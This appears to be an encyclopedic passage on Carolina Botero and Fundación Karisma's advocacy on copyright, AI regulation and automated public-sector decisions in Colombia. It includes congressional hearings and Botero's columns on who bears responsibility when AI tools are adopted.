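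The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has more direct influence on copyright, because governments negotiate treaties there that bind the countries that join them. Karisma is an observer on its copyright committee, so it can contribute to debates but not vote. Karisma wanted an exception for text and data mining, in which researchers use software to copy many works and look for patterns. Such copying can infringe copyright even if no one reads the copies. Karisma argued that most Latin American countries lacked a suitable exception, and that this put their researchers at a disadvantage to those in the United States and the European Union, including in work on AI.

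Karisma also supported Latin American governments that wanted digital platforms to pay authors and performers more fairly. Artists wanted this too, including some who had opposed Botero over the 2011 copyright bill. As an observer at WIPO, Karisma could do little more than persuade, but by its own account it helped keep the debate open and made the region's delegations more aware of data mining.

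Karisma often worked through alliances. It belonged to Alsur, a group of Latin American digital rights organisations, to the Latin American and Caribbean group of IFEX, and to a regional coalition on access to knowledge. In 2023 it commented with Alsur on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in 2024. Karisma contributed to the part on regulating AI, both in these comments and in a separate submission with Global Partners Digital, a British organisation. Karisma reported that the UN had received the comments with Alsur, but this does not show that they changed the agreement. Latin American groups had already answered an international consultation on ethics and data protection in AI in 2019 because they wanted the region's perspectives in the debate.

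### AI and automated decisions in 2023

In its annual report, Fundación Karisma described concerns about AI as central to its work in 2023. It wanted regulation that suited Colombian conditions and covered automated decision systems, meaning software, with or without AI, that makes or supports decisions about people. It was most concerned about the state's use of these systems.

Karisma's concerns extended beyond AI to the government's plan for a universal income register. If officials use such a register to decide who receives a benefit, a family could lose its payment because of a wrong figure, even if the software is simple. Karisma asked the national planning department to make the system transparent, ensure that the technology did not exclude people, and respect the autonomy of the communities it affected.

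Karisma also spoke at a congressional hearing on bill 200 of 2023, which sought to define AI and set limits on its development and use. Karisma asked legislators to involve everyone with a stake in the law, make sure the rules would work in practice, and revise the definitions, which would determine which systems the law covered. These requests were mostly about how to write the law, and in its summary of them, Karisma did not name any use of AI that Congress should ban.

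The Constitutional Court considered the use of AI in the courts after a judge used ChatGPT to help write a ruling. Karisma submitted an opinion as part of a digital rights network, then answered the judges' follow-up questions in a second submission. Karisma presented all this work as the organisation's own. Botero had told its board that year that she intended to leave, and Juan Diego Castañeda was acting director during the transition.

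## Adviser and columnist: her work and views on AI since 2024

María Catalina Moreno and Juan Diego Castañeda took over from Botero as co-directors on 1 February 2024. In a press release the next day, Fundación Karisma (2024) stressed that she was stepping down voluntarily after more than ten years. Both successors already worked there. Castañeda had been acting director for some months, in what Botero called a pilot to test the organisation's resilience. Moreno had coordinated projects and co-written Botero's report on content moderation.

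In the farewell letter that Fundación Karisma printed in its annual report, Botero said she was leaving partly because she believed in the democratic principle of alternation of power and thought a change of leaders "positive and necessary". The principle had particular meaning at Karisma, where she had succeeded her father. She was also proud that the process would strengthen new leaders in a field that needed more voices and a wider range of views. The year of preparation and the trial period support her account of a planned departure, though people seldom mention quarrels in farewell letters.

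She became an adviser to the directors and was to work with the board on the rest of the transition "for a time". She also wrote that she was going in other directions and was ready for new challenges, so she probably never meant the post to be permanent.

On 12 September 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gave her an award in San Francisco for fostering digital rights in Latin America. EFF credited her with making Karisma an outspoken voice on free expression, privacy and access to knowledge, with influence beyond Colombia. At the ceremony, it also cited her role in defeating the 2011 copyright bill and her refusal to back down under government pressure. In her speech, she called "quiet work" a particularly thankless part of the job in countries like Colombia, where resources are few and digital rights are not on the public agenda.

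Profiles of Botero differ on her present role. Creative Commons still calls her Karisma's CEO, which has been wrong since February 2024. The Carnegie Endowment correctly calls her the former CEO, which doesn't rule out an advisory post. Universidad de los Andes' *8ª Sesión Mesa Multiactor para la Regulación de la IA en Colombia*, the programme for a March 2025 meeting, lists her as adviser to the directors. In September 2025 a congressional committee invited her as Carolina Botero "of Fundación Karisma", but gave no title. The strongest recent evidence is for her work as a columnist, because *El Espectador* published her column *¿Y si la tecnología deja de funcionar?* (2026) on 20 November 2026. She may still advise Karisma, but the March 2025 programme is too old to confirm it, especially since she expected to hold the post only for a time.

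### The debate on automated decisions

The March 2025 meeting was the eighth session of a working group on AI regulation. The Universidad de los Andes, the Universidad Externado and Colombia's ombudsman organised it. The group, which filed comments on an AI bill under the name Mesa Multiactor, says it held twelve sessions between 2023 and 2025. Participants came from the government, the courts, technology companies, law firms, trade unions, universities and civil society. They also included the societies that collect royalties for authors, which Botero had attacked in her early columns.

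The session on 13 March dealt with automated decisions in the public sector. Morales Rueda (2026), an independent researcher in Bogotá, lists the courts, financial supervision, subsidies and predictive medicine among the areas where Colombia increasingly uses AI, and warns that public bodies can adopt such systems faster than the state makes rules for them. Mistakes in this sector are hard to escape because a family that loses a state subsidy can't apply to another state, the way a customer rejected by one bank's software can try another bank.

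Botero had a twenty-minute slot after Santiago Pardo Rodríguez, who is responsible for digital rights and free expression at the ombudsman's office. The participants then divided into working groups and presented their conclusions. The programme lists only speakers and times, so it does not record her position or any reply to it.

Six months later, on 25 September 2025, a committee of the House of Representatives took up part of the same subject at a hearing on two bills to update Colombia's 2012 data protection law. The Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública número 8 de 2025* (2026), published in January, lists Botero among the invited guests, but this does not show that she attended or spoke. Karisma was apparently represented, because Sebastián León Giraldo of the Universidad de los Andes mentioned that someone from the organisation, a partner in his research, was sitting nearby.

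The government's bill would let people object to automated decisions that harm them or violate their fundamental rights. Juan Carlos Upegui, apparently the same lawyer who had sued for CoronApp's source code, presented it for the data protection authority. León Giraldo welcomed the new right but thought it was not enough. He also asked for a meaningful explanation of the factors behind a decision, a record that investigators could trace, and effective human review. He said none of this would require opening the code.

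Pardo wanted the law to name algorithmic transparency as one of its purposes, and cited the Constitutional Court's 2025 ruling on CoronApp's source code. His proposal and León Giraldo's serve different needs. With an explanation, a rejected applicant can see which facts counted against her and correct, for example, a wrong income figure. Access to the code can help a specialist check whether the system works as the authorities describe it.

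León Giraldo also reported that young people in his consortium's research, which covered Colombia, Kenya, Ghana and Vietnam, feared excessive surveillance by states and companies. He asked for strict limits on biometric data, such as face scans, including a test of whether an organisation needs them. Fundación Karisma had taken a similar position three years earlier in its slides *IA y regulacion* (2022). It accepted that facial recognition was useful for confirming identity in online commerce, but reported calls for a moratorium on its use to watch public spaces until there was more information and regulation.

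### Her column and the question of responsibility

Botero was writing for *El Espectador* by the early 2010s, when copyright was her main subject. In 2024, EFF described her as a frequent contributor to *El Espectador* and *La Silla Vacía*, a Colombian news site.

Her subjects widened as Karisma's did. The 2022 slides on AI link to a column in which she called manipulated pornography a growing form of digital gender violence. Image-generating AI makes it easier to fake a sexual scene involving a real person, using only an ordinary photograph of the victim. The column connects her interest in AI with Karisma's older work on the harassment of women journalists.

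In 2026 she wrote a two-part column on responsibility. In the second part, *La responsabilidad tampoco desaparece cuando usamos IA (parte 2)* (Botero Cabrera, 2026), published on 11 September, she asked what responsibility falls on "whoever decides to integrate an AI tool" into a process that affects other people. Her general answer, which is also the title, is that responsibility does not disappear when we use AI either.

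Her question is about whoever chose to use the tool, not the company that trained the model or the person affected by the result. Suppose a city buys software that scores applications for a housing subsidy. The seller knows how the software performed in tests but may not know what the city will do with the scores, and the clerk who handles an application may have no way to check its score. The official who built the software into the procedure decided whether a low score ends an application or sends it to a second reader, whether applicants are told they have a score, and who can correct a mistake. Those decisions can matter more to an applicant than the software's error rate, and they are a good reason to hold the official responsible even when the error began in the model.

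CoronApp had already shown that it can be unclear which institution is responsible for how a technology is used, since neither the National Institute of Health nor the health ministry answered for the airport staff who made passengers download it. Responsibility is clearer in the case of the Colombian judge who used ChatGPT to help write a ruling, because the judge both chose the tool and signed the decision.

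The official cannot be responsible for everything. A small town hall cannot examine a large company's model, and if the law made it solely responsible, the seller would have less reason to disclose known faults. The official must therefore answer for choosing the tool, and the seller for what it sold.

Iván Darío Marrugo, who spoke for a network of data protection officers at the September 2025 hearing, proposed a practical way to establish who is responsible inside an organisation. He wanted the law to create the post of data protection officer, and organisations to be able to show that they run a real protection programme. The network had an interest in the proposal, which would create work for its more than 700 members. The proposal would still give people with complaints someone to approach, but an officer who cannot stop the purchase of a bad system has only part of the responsibility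 Botero asked about.

### A differing view

Víctor Andrés Ayalde Lemus, an academic and adviser who gave his personal opinion at the same hearing, also emphasized responsibility. According to the Gaceta del Congreso, he argued that the law should focus less on formalities and more on the accountability of those who process data. But he wanted a balanced approach to AI and automated decisions that avoided limiting them, because using personal data can also secure people's rights, including the rights to health and education.

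He also wanted to keep "legitimate interest" as a ground for using data. In European law, this ground lets an organisation process someone's data without consent if it has a good reason that the person's interests do not outweigh. Upegui opposed adding grounds beyond the law and the individual's will. A company that can rely on legitimate interest may not need to ask people before running their data through a new AI tool.

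Ayalde's argument has some force. A government that compares its records by computer may find families who are entitled to a benefit but never applied, and a strict rule against automated decisions could leave them without it. Detailed paperwork can also take up staff time without protecting anyone. His approach is weaker when the affected person doesn't know anything has gone wrong. León Giraldo told the committee that none of the participants in his research had heard of the 2012 data protection law. People who don't know their rights are unlikely to complain, so an organisation that is accountable only after harm occurs may never be held accountable. Requiring organisations to explain decisions and offer human review would reach some of those people earlier.

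León Giraldo's example from the health system shows why the choice of process matters even when the data are correct. Some Colombians share a mobile phone, so a message from a health service can reveal one person's HIV diagnosis to another. A more accurate system would not prevent this, so before the messages go out, someone has to ask who else may read them.

Botero's principle that whoever adopts an AI tool remains responsible for it is compatible with either approach to the law. Ayalde could accept it and still oppose limits on automated decisions, and León Giraldo could use it to justify duties that apply before any harm occurs. The principle does rule out the excuse that the software made the decision.

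Nine days after her column, her newspaper emphasized a different risk. El Espectador's editorial *No, la IA no nos va a aniquilar, pero hay otros riesgos* (2026) rejected the idea that AI would annihilate humanity, but warned that a malicious actor could do great harm if people kept building opaque systems able to act without supervision. It called for fast and effective regulation. Botero's question also covers harm done without malice, such as when an official carelessly trusts a score. Rules against misuse would do little to prevent that, and criminals would hardly be stopped by a duty on institutions that adopt AI.

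In the title of her 20 November column, Botero Cabrera asked what happens if technology stops working. She wrote that the previous week had been a reminder of how daily life depends on systems. *El Espectador* tagged the column "technology" and "Microsoft" rather than AI, but the question also applies to AI tools. If the city in the housing example closes its counter and dismisses the staff who used to assess applications, people will have no way to apply when the software breaks down. The official who adopts the software therefore has to plan for outages as well as errors.
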